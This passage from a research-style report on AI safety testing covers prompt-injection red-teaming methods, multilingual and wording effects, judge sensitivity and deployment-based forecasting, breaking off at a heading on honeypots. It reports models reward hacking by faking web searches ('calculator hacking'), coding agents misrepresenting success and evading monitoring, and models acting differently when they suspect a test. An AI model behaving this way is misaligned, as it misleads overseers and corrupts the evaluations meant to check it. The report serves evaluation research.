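Developers also use successful attacks to train models to resist them, so repetitive attacks could leave gaps in a model's defences. In the experiment with two attack templates, training made one unfamiliar family of attacks more successful. That family was an exception, and the average success rate across all the unfamiliar fixed attacks that He, Wang and colleagues tried fell from 33.3% to 19.6%.

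The training also gave limited protection against an attacker that adapted. A program that searched for new attacks succeeded in 57.5% of cases before the training and 40.0% afterwards. The model also became less useful to ordinary users, as the share of tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 61.9% to 49.5%. The experiment didn't include an equally large set of more varied attacks, so it's unclear how much of the remaining weakness came from repetition.

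To test a remedy, the same researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack and built a dictionary of recurring strategies. They then gave the attacker a higher reward for attacks that the strategies in the dictionary didn't account for. Like removing the goal from an embedding, this method compares attacks by how they work and ignores much of their wording.

They divided the attacker's training into five phases, trained a fresh copy of the defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested each copy on a family of attacks it hadn't seen. Without the extra reward, the success rate of those unseen attacks rose from 20% after the first phase to 25% after the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. Much of that drop reflects the high starting rate, and the final rates differed by only five percentage points. The result supports using varied training material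 but doesn't show a large benefit.

*DiveR-CT* also reports that its more varied attacks were better material for safety training. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of jailbreaks in which models resisted unfamiliar attacks better when the training examples covered more skills. The number of examples stayed the same, so the study tests variety more fairly than one that adds more attacks.

### The case for depth

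A broad search can give each kind of attack too little effort. In AUTOPI's results, three techniques never succeeded for AUTOPI but did succeed for at least one other attacker. This may be partly because AUTOPI stopped at its first success in each scenario, before it had tried everything on its list. A tester who had used only AUTOPI might have concluded that the target resisted all three techniques, but a few failed attempts at a technique are weak evidence that a more persistent attacker would also fail.

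A narrow, deep search can also find more vulnerable scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis ran a second version of AUTOPI that ignored the taxonomy and kept revising the standard attack. With up to 529 attempts per scenario, it succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios, compared with 42.9% for the broad version. Its successful attacks covered only 20 techniques, and 99% of these attacks kept some feature of the original. A developer would learn much more from the narrow search about which tasks an attacker could disrupt, but more from the broad search about which techniques work.

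The best way to divide attempts among techniques depends on how attacks succeed. Suppose three of ten techniques can work on a model, and each attempt at one of those three has an independent 10% chance of success. A tester who tries every technique ten times will find about two of the three on average. A tester who makes all 100 attempts with one randomly chosen technique has a 30% chance of finding any. But if a successful attack takes 20 rounds of revision to develop, the first tester will find nothing, while the second still has a 30% chance.

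Real attackers benefit from revising their attempts. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that could learn from each response succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and that the difference grew with the number of attempts.

Revision also depends on a good starting attack. On AgentDojo, the standard attack succeeded in about 10% of scenarios before any revision, because its designers had written it for that benchmark. On another benchmark, IPI Arena, the same unrevised attack failed in all 41 scenarios. Revising it produced successes in 12 of them, and the broad version of AUTOPI succeeded in 14. That difference is too small to rank the two methods, but depth no longer had the large advantage it had on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, the broad and deep versions together succeeded in 70.6% of scenarios and covered 32 of the 34 techniques, using 1.75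 times as much computing as the broad search alone.

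## Which changes to an input alter what a test finds?

A tester who can't search every kind of input both broadly and deeply has to choose which features to vary. Experiments show that a test's result can depend on the wording, the language, the setting and the people who do the testing. The average effects are often under 15 percentage points, but the effects can be much larger for particular models or attack techniques. Some differences come from how responses are scored, even when the model behaves the same way.

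### Wording

Rewording a request can change whether a model refuses it without much changing the harm in the model's responses. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports an experiment on five sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model. The researchers replaced some of the words in harmful requests that each model had refused, between 445 and 623 per model. Explicit refusals fell by 20 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter model and by 8 in the 27-billion-parameter one, with the other three in between. A second automated judge recorded similar drops.

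However, the share of responses judged harmful rose by less than 3 points in any model, and it fell slightly in the smallest. A tester who counted refusals would conclude that the new wording had made the models noticeably less safe, while one who counted harmful responses would see almost no change.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter even more. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares twelve versions of the instructions for one judge, a Claude Sonnet model. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. Most of this sensitivity came from surface phrasing. Across the six models tested, the rate varied by an average of 13.4 points over all twelve versions, and by 10.8 points between versions that differed only in phrasing. A tester who rewords the inputs and the judge's instructions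 together therefore can't tell which of them changed the result.

Many benchmarks contain only one version of each request. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that benchmarks of needless refusals can measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, but not whether it would have answered a paraphrase. A tester needs several versions of the same request to find that out.

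#### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) builds a test from elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a formatting rule. The test measures capability, not safety, but it shows how much can depend on small variations.

The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The logic and difficulty are meant to stay the same, although the correct answer may change. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers the researchers estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each version in a family four times.

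| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first five models in the table scored best of the 18 tested and averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Some drop was inevitable, since 16 tries give a model more chances to fail than one does. If every answer from these five models had the same independent 3% chance of being wrong, they would get all 16 right only about 60% of the time. They did much better than that because a model that got a question wrong once tended to get it wrong again, which concentrated its errors in fewer questions.

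The errors were hardly concentrated in particular families, though. If a model's results on the four versions had been unrelated, the top five models would have passed about 83% of families, which is close to the actual figure. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one version.

Passing one version was therefore weak evidence that a model would pass the others. This conflicts with the assumption in adaptive random testing that similar inputs will produce similar results. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Models answered that variant wrongly 78 times out of 108, compared with 11 times out of 324 for the other three versions combined. Reviewers had checked that the logic was the same in all four, so the change must have altered something that affects models but not people.

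Kelly and colleagues selected the questions to expose such weaknesses, keeping an original or a variant only if at least one model in a trial group got it wrong. An ordinary paraphrase may well cause fewer errors. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models passed 83% to 97% of the families that used only text, but 64% to 89% of those with images. The result is a good reason to include several versions of an important safety question, but it doesn't show how often a paraphrase turns a safe response into a harmful one.

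### Language

Language is easier to isolate than most features, because a tester can put the same request in different languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages for an international network of government AI safety institutes. It reported the results without identifying which model produced them. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Native speakers checked the translations, and people made the final judgment on whether each response was acceptable.

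On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Responses in most languages were acceptable slightly less often than in English, but no language fell more than about 10% to 15% below it. The gap was wider for jailbreak prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of them. On privacy, responses in English were acceptable less often than in the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. Testers therefore can't assume that a model is safest in English.

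A model may fail at similar rates in two languages but on different prompts. The models gave a bad response in Cantonese and an acceptable one in English about as often as the reverse. An English test would have estimated the Cantonese failure rate quite well but missed many of the individual failures in Cantonese.

#### Real differences and scoring errors

When the English response and its counterpart got different verdicts, the annotators attributed more than 80% of these disagreements to real differences in what the model had written. The rest resulted from the annotators' own judgement.

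The automated judge was less dependable, disagreeing with the human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These error rates are about as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. The most common disagreement was over responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. The judge often marked these responses as acceptable. Someone who relied on the judge alone would probably have overestimated the models' safety, and by different amounts in different languages.

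Translation can also change what a prompt tests. The annotators for Cantonese judged the responses by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired, so a prompt intended to elicit a copyright violation no longer tested for one. In Telugu and some other languages, a model sometimes produced gibberish, which reflects its command of the language more than its safeguards. Vij and colleagues ran the test only once per language, so small differences could be due to chance.

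#### Attackers working in two languages

A contest between human attackers can show more of what a determined attacker could do in each language than a fixed set of translated prompts can. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes one held in January 2026. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract hidden text from seven simulated apps, attempting the same seven tasks in English and in a language of their own country. The organisers sorted the participants' techniques into four groups.

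| Group of techniques | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting differences in how well the app understands each language | 48% | 59% |
| Exploiting how the app processes characters | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority or social custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46% | 47% |

A simple average over the four groups of techniques is 38% in English and 46% in the other languages, an increase of 8 points. But one group rose by 31 points and another fell by 11.

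The contest didn't control which techniques participants used, and experience with a task in one language could have helped them in the other. But the direction of the language effect clearly varied with the technique and between languages. Vietnamese participants quickly found an approach that solved the easy tasks in Vietnamese, but they had much less success when they tried Vietnamese prompts on apps set up in other languages, such as Malay. "Languages other than English" is therefore too broad to treat as a single kind of input.

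### Conversation length and setting

The evidence on conversation length is weaker, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the number of attack rounds among the things that can significantly influence what red teamers find. Length often depends on the rules of the exercise. In an earlier Singapore contest, in 2024, 86.1% of the successful attempts took one message, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). But the organisers awarded three points for a success with one message and one point for a success with three. In other exercises, successful and unsuccessful conversations have averaged from about 7 to more than 16 exchanges.

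None of these figures shows whether a longer conversation makes a model less safe. A long conversation gives the model more text to take into account, gives the attacker more attempts, and lets the attacker learn from each response. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to make the same final request with and without earlier messages, and allow the same number of attempts both times. The US government auditors who got harmful information from four chatbots after initial refusals showed that persistence can work, but they didn't separate these effects either.

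The setting can make an even larger difference. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, resisted prompt injections far better in a coding environment than when operating a computer through its graphical interface. But Anthropic's two tests used different tasks as well as different tools, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of either.

Tools also make new kinds of failure possible. A chatbot without access to private files can't leak them, however many prompts it receives. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes a joint exercise on agents (models that plan and carry out tasks with tools) that included tests for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a related evaluation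 with South Korea, which examined whether agents could complete routine work without leaking data.

A model's settings also affect what a test finds, even though they aren't part of the input. Many models can be set to reason more or less before they answer. When Kelly and colleagues lowered this effort from the highest level they tested to a low one, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for getting all 16 tries right fell from 67.6% to 35.3%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 2.5 points. Safety results at one level of effort may therefore be a poor guide to results at another, although these findings again concern capability rather than safety.

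### The instructions testers receive

Red teamers usually work from written instructions, which affect every input they produce. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Their instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and from no definition of harm to a detailed one.

The researchers then ran a simulation to measure the effect. They took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three types of harm: to people's autonomy, bodies and minds. Each version named the harm at one of three levels of detail, from the broad type to a specific example. This produced 45 sets of instructions. An automated attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five open models, for 22,500 attacks in all, of which 20,812 gave usable results.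 The attacker, its method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / by specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without definitions of harm / with definitions | 18.7% / 15.1% |

Examples may have helped because the attacker could imitate them. But whether the instructions included examples or definitions depended on which of the five exercises they came from, so something else about those exercises could explain the difference. The researchers controlled only the type of harm and the level of detail.

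They also estimated that a typical difference between types of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical difference between target models. Those ratios would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of which harm to test for matters nearly as much as the choice of model. That may not hold for a wider range of models, since all five targets came from two developers. The same patterns did appear when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target.

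When a red team reports few harms of a certain type, its instructions may therefore be part of the reason. But the attackers in this experiment were language models, and people might follow the same instructions differently.

### Who the testers are

The evidence that a varied group of testers recognises more kinds of failure is stronger than the evidence that it produces varied inputs, though the second claim also seems plausible.

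The most direct experiment is *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a Google model. Each person received a random combination of instructions on which safety rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be and what sort of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group defined by race, gender or both. Members of the named group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders the other half.

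The two sets of attackers did not differ significantly in how often they succeeded, but the judges' backgrounds did matter. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the rule on hate speech in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that was not significant. Members of the group were more likely to object to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model merely failed to challenge something the user said.

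The 2024 Singapore contest shows how local knowledge can help testers notice bias. One tester asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave each man a name that matched a local stereotype about which ethnic group commits which offence. A tester from elsewhere might not have recognised the stereotypes.

Before that contest, experts from nine countries listed the biases that most concerned them. India's list included caste, South Korea's included physical appearance, and geography came first on Vietnam's because of stereotypes about northerners and southerners. A team from one country would probably have left some of these out. The organisers then grouped the concerns into five categories and gave bonus points for covering at least four. The inputs were varied partly because of this scoring.

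Scoring can also complicate comparisons, as it did in the same contest. Annotators confirmed bias in 67.2% of the responses that testers reported in regional languages, but in only 49.2% of those reported in English. IMDA takes the gap as a sign that safeguards are weaker in the regional languages, but acknowledges that the testers' language skills and other factors could have influenced it. The percentages also leave out every response that the testers didn't report, so they measure how often annotators agreed with testers rather than how often the models failed. The annotators also differed, with staff affiliated with IMDA scoring the English responses and a separate annotator for each country scoring the rest.

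#### Does a varied group write varied inputs?

Newer studies don't settle the question. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes 20 people who tried to elicit stereotypes about their own group and succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts. This shows that people in a stereotyped group can find such failures, but not whether they find more failures than outsiders would, or different ones.

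*PersonaTeaming* (2026) gives an automated attacker invented identities, including a political strategist and a stay-at-home mother. Without them, the most distinctive words in its successful attacks mostly came from historical scenarios. Identities based on professional red teamers led to a wider range of strategies, and those based on ordinary users to more storytelling and persuasion. This supports the idea that different people would write different inputs, but a language model's portrayal of a mother may be only a stereotype.

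The instructions testers receive may matter more than their identity. Weidinger and colleagues compared their STAR conversations with those from two earlier exercises that gave testers much more freedom, one by Anthropic and one at DEF CON, a hacker conference. They sorted similar-sized samples from all three into the same 20 clusters. Applying the entropy measure described earlier to the counts gives an effective number of about 10 clusters for STAR, 11 for Anthropic and 13 for DEF CON. So the detailed instructions didn't increase the overall spread of topics, but they did direct testers to the intended ones, with attacks spread fairly evenly over most of the racial and gender groups.

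All three exercises included few conversations about advice and recommendations. These made up 30% of a sample of real conversations that users had flagged as unsatisfactory, but only 1.3% of STAR's conversations and about 0.5% of those from each of the other two. Hundreds of people all asked to attack a model may think of many different attacks and still neglect the ordinary requests that go wrong.

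To test properly whether varied teams write more varied inputs, researchers would need to give the same instructions to varied and uniform teams of the same size, then compare the spread of their inputs. Until someone does this, the best reason to recruit varied testers is that they can add to the list of possible harms and recognise failures that others would miss. Evaluators still have to check whether the inputs these testers write are varied.

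### Comparing the sizes of the effects

| Change | What the researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some words replaced | Refusals of harmful requests | 8 to 20 points lower |
| Some words replaced | Harmful responses | 1 point lower to 3 points higher |
| Prompts translated from English | Acceptable responses | At most 10% to 15% lower |
| Regional language instead of English | Successful attacks, by technique | 11 points lower to 31 points higher |
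| Different type of harm in the instructions | Successful attacks | About 3 points |
| Attacker belongs to the targeted group | Successful attacks | No significant difference |
| Annotator belongs to the targeted group | Hate speech flagged | 9 points higher |
| Judge's instructions reworded | Harmful responses from one model | Range of 24 points |

These figures can't be used to rank the changes, because the studies used different models and measured different things. The importance of a change also depends on the starting rate. An increase of five percentage points multiplies the number of failures by six if the rate was 1%, but raises it by only an eighth if the rate was 40%. The researchers also chose how large a change to make. Replacing a few words is a small change of wording, while moving from English to Khmer is a large change of language.

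In the last row, rewording the judge's instructions changed one model's result more than most of the changes to the inputs did. Before attributing a difference to the inputs, a tester should therefore keep those instructions fixed and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts in every condition.

### When two changes interact

Most of these experiments change one feature at a time. That works well if each change has the same effect regardless of the others. Two changes interact if the effect of one depends on the other, and the size of the interaction is:

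interaction = *f*(both) − *f*(first only) − *f*(second only) + *f*(neither)

Here *f* is the failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 1% of typed questions in English, 1% of typed questions in Polish and 1% of photographed questions in English, but on 40% of photographed questions in Polish. The interaction is 40 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 39 percentage points. A tester who started with typed English and changed one feature at a time would see a 1% failure rate in every condition, and might reasonably conclude that neither language nor medium matters.

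The results of the 2026 Singapore contest include an interaction of about this size. Switching from English to regional languages raised the success rate of techniques that exploit character processing by 31 points and lowered that of appeals to authority or custom by 11, a difference of 42 points. Comparing the languages using only one of these groups of techniques would have led to the opposite conclusion from using only the other.

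Weidinger and colleagues found that neither the race nor the gender of the targeted group, considered separately, made a significant difference to how often the tested model produced hate speech or stereotypes. But a statistical model that included combinations of race and gender fitted the results significantly better than one that treated them separately. The tested model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men.

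The effect of more detailed red-team instructions also varied by harm. In Feffer and colleagues' simulation, naming a specific harm instead of a broad type lowered the success rate from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy, but raised it from 20.7% to 22.7% for psychological harm. Answer format mattered too, as models that Dubiński and colleagues had trained on insecure code misbehaved far more on ordinary questions when they had to answer in a code format.

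Testing one change at a time leaves out most combinations. With nine features and ten values for each, a tester who starts from one standard input and changes a single feature each time needs 82 inputs, which include only 684 of the 3,600 possible pairs of values. A covering array from combinatorial testing can include every pair at least once in 121 inputs, about 50% more.

Estimating an interaction between two features as precisely as the average effect of either one takes about four times as many inputs, when each feature has two values and the four combinations get equal numbers of inputs. Each added feature also multiplies the number of combinations, which is partly why Weidinger and colleagues limited the groups in their study. A tester with a limited budget can test many pairs of features with a few inputs each, then concentrate on the few pairs that look suspicious or that earlier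 results point to. Language and attack technique are an obvious pair to start with.

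## Should test inputs be spread widely or drawn from real use?

A widely spread test set is better for finding rare failures, while a sample of real use is better for estimating how often failures will occur. However, a sample of real use reflects how people used an earlier model. Testers can get much of the benefit of both by dividing inputs into categories, sampling each category separately, and weighting the results by how common each category is in real use.

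### The case for each approach

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, favour real conversations but still call traditional tests crucial for rare, severe failures. They object only to using those tests to predict everyday misbehaviour, because the tests may leave out many of the situations in which people use a model, their inputs are a deliberately distorted selection, and models can often tell that they are being tested. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use and adversarial audits, each of which has shortcomings.

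The distortion can be severe when testers build a test set from inputs that made an earlier model fail. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 1% of inputs, but the two sets of failures are unrelated. On a test set made entirely of the old model's failures, the old model would fail every time and the new one about 1% of the time. The new model would look a hundred times safer, although the two are equally safe in use. The set would also contain hardly any of the inputs that only the new model handles badly.

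Real conversations include few unusual or hostile inputs. A larger sample helps find rare failures, but not those that depend on an attacker who hasn't turned up yet or a feature the company is about to launch.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation tests a new model on real conversations before the public can use it. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and remove identifying details. Cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages, which discards the old model's reply.
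2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated auditor to search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then have a grading model check the replies for each kind. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates with the forecast.

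The last step is unusual in safety testing, because it lets a developer find out whether the test was right.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For each of the last three models, they used conversations with the previous model to forecast how often the new one would show 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven of these were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were signs of misalignment, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing so.

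They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The forecasts for the two earlier models were retrospective.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For a true rate of 10 in 100,000 messages, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The 60 forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and a forecaster who knew only that such gaps persist would also get a high correlation.

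Predicting how a rate will change from one model to the next is harder. Williams and colleagues compared their method, Deployment Simulation, with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real inputs that had previously made models misbehave, covering nine kinds of harmful content. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Over all 27 cases, including those with little change, the gap was smaller, with 20 correct predictions against 16.

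The table below shows five of the nine kinds for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The last two columns are rates per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of content | Unsafe responses to hard prompts | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
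| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 11.5 | 11.4 → 13.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |

Someone who saw only the results on the hard prompts would have thought that OpenAI had eliminated help with non-violent wrongdoing, when the real rate had fallen by about a seventh. For extremism, none of the four models gave an unsafe response to the hard prompts, so the prompts could not predict any change. The real rate changed substantially at all three releases, which accounts for half of the hard prompts' six mistakes. Deployment Simulation predicted the right direction each time, though its forecast for GPT-5.4 was much too low.

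Williams and colleagues also tried a method that takes much less work, predicting that every rate would stay where it was under the previous model, and it did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, but its average score was no better. It was closer in eight of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about those cases, but nobody can pick them out before release, so developers also have to accept the simulation's errors on the rest.

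#### Calculator hacking

The method's best result so far involves a failure nobody had thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and regards it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.1's release and found that their automated auditor would have revealed the behaviour beforehand.

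Ordinary requests brought out the behaviour without anyone having to write an input about calculators, even though the old model hadn't shown it in the original conversations. This is a strong argument for including real use in a test set, but it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour that the researchers found in hindsight.

The method's forecast for calculator hacking was also its worst. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate would stay at GPT-5.2's 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

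#### Do past users make a good sample?

To check how much using old conversations hurt the forecasts, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and compared the results with what it had originally done. The users and the model were the same, so any difference had to come from the replay itself. Replay was the main source of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without the error from replay, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect this error came mainly from technical differences between their replay system and the real service, which they have since addressed.

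The objection that a sample reflects past users mattered less than one might expect, at least for these models, which were successive versions of one product released a few months apart. A new tool that changed what people asked for would be a harder test. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more over time under a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the service may explain some of this. The researchers now think it may be better to use only the most recent conversations.

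The sample also excluded users who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, along with temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and requests from other companies' software. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects they most want to keep private, and bad answers on those subjects could do the most harm. Evaluators can learn little about such conversations from the forecasts, however large the sample.

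OpenAI also doesn't expect the method, as used in these experiments, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Because the new model writes only one reply, the simulation can't show how a user would respond or where the conversation would go next. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

#### Public conversations for outside testers

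Outside assessors usually can't see users' conversations with a company's models. OpenAI acknowledges that this leaves the most informative evidence about a model with the company that built it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three models.

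Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. (The factor of 1.5 given earlier is a median, which large errors affect less.) The WildChat forecasts also correctly picked which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That is modest, but the conversations were at least a year and a half old and came from people using much weaker models. It is unclear whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models, since its users were all talking to ChatGPT.

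Outsiders can also study real use after a release. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents from a public dataset and from her own organisation, Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. If the sessions were a random sample, the estimated range for each true rate would be about 1.7% to 2.3%. But that range applies only to sessions like those in the collection, and people who share their coding sessions may use agents differently from people who don't.

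### Tests that all look like tests

A set of inputs can cover a hundred topics and still be narrow if every input is recognisably a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. If this awareness changes how a model behaves, testers whose inputs always trigger it will see only how the model behaves when it suspects a test, even if they add more topics.

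Williams and colleagues measured how easy the usual tests are to spot. They gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. The tests included 15 sets designed to detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people overseeing it. The subjects included game theory, marking e-mails, mathematics, long documents and cooperation with other agents. GPT-5.2 identified more than 99% of the records in every set as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out the model or asking for help with homework. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

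GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". A tester who varied the subject but kept the format would leave these clues in place.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks. The researchers also looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how people are overseeing or scoring the model. GPT-5.2 did this in 96% of runs in a set about sabotaging a safety evaluation, but in none from two sets about literature and long documents. The average over all 15 sets was 62%, mainly because the sabotage set made up roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 runs.

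#### Awareness can make a model look safer or less safe

A model may behave well only when it suspects a test, and there is some evidence for this worry. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) summarises a talk by the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The talk described experiments that directly changed a model's awareness of being tested. Removing that awareness increased covert misbehaviour, and adding it reduced it. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

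But OpenAI later found a large effect in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. They compared the agents' success rates in safety tests and in real work, using real decisions that depended on a comparable distinction. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

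That comparison can't show what caused the gap, because real tasks differ from tests in many ways. The researchers therefore ran an experiment that changed only what they told the model about the test. Telling the model that the test was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate.

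Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that a test was checking whether it respected warnings, but only 18% of the time when told that the same test was checking its resistance to prompt injection.

A likely explanation is that a warning in a file or a tool's output looks much like an instruction planted by an attacker. A model should ignore such text to guard against prompt injection, but act on it to respect warnings. If so, the model's response may have been reasonable both times. Neither figure measures how often it would respect a warning in real work, where nobody states a purpose.

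Testers could look for this problem by varying where a warning comes from and how official it looks, and by checking the model's written reasoning for its guess about the purpose. A test set that covers 50 subjects but uses one style of warning could lead the model to make the same wrong guess 50 times.

#### Is awareness increasing?

The measurements don't all agree, partly because they cover different things. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and made a substantive choice partly on that basis in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Brinsa reports that OpenAI also says each new generation of its models shows more evaluation awareness.

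Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a preliminary version of GPT-5.5, Forkast reported. The newer model may have been less likely to suspect a test, or just less likely to mention it.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, and by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell which way to adjust the audit's results. The experiments by Hsu and Arnesen show why guessing the direction is risky.

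### Scenarios built for both variety and realism

Testers can't wait for every dangerous situation to occur in a real conversation, so they have to invent some. The hard part is inventing many different situations that a model will treat as real.

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates much of this work. A researcher provides the spread by listing situations, such as an assistant discovering fraud at the company where it works, and describing each in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user, writes the system instructions and makes up the results of any tool calls, adapting to the target model as the conversation develops. A third model scores the transcript for various kinds of misbehaviour.

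One weakness is that the same auditor writes every scenario. If it tends to invent tidy documents or implausibly convenient evidence, these may appear in all the scenarios, whatever their subject. Anthropic's second version of Petri added new scenarios and a classifier to detect unrealistic material. Anthropic has since donated the tool, and Meridian Labs has published a third version.

#### Honeypots

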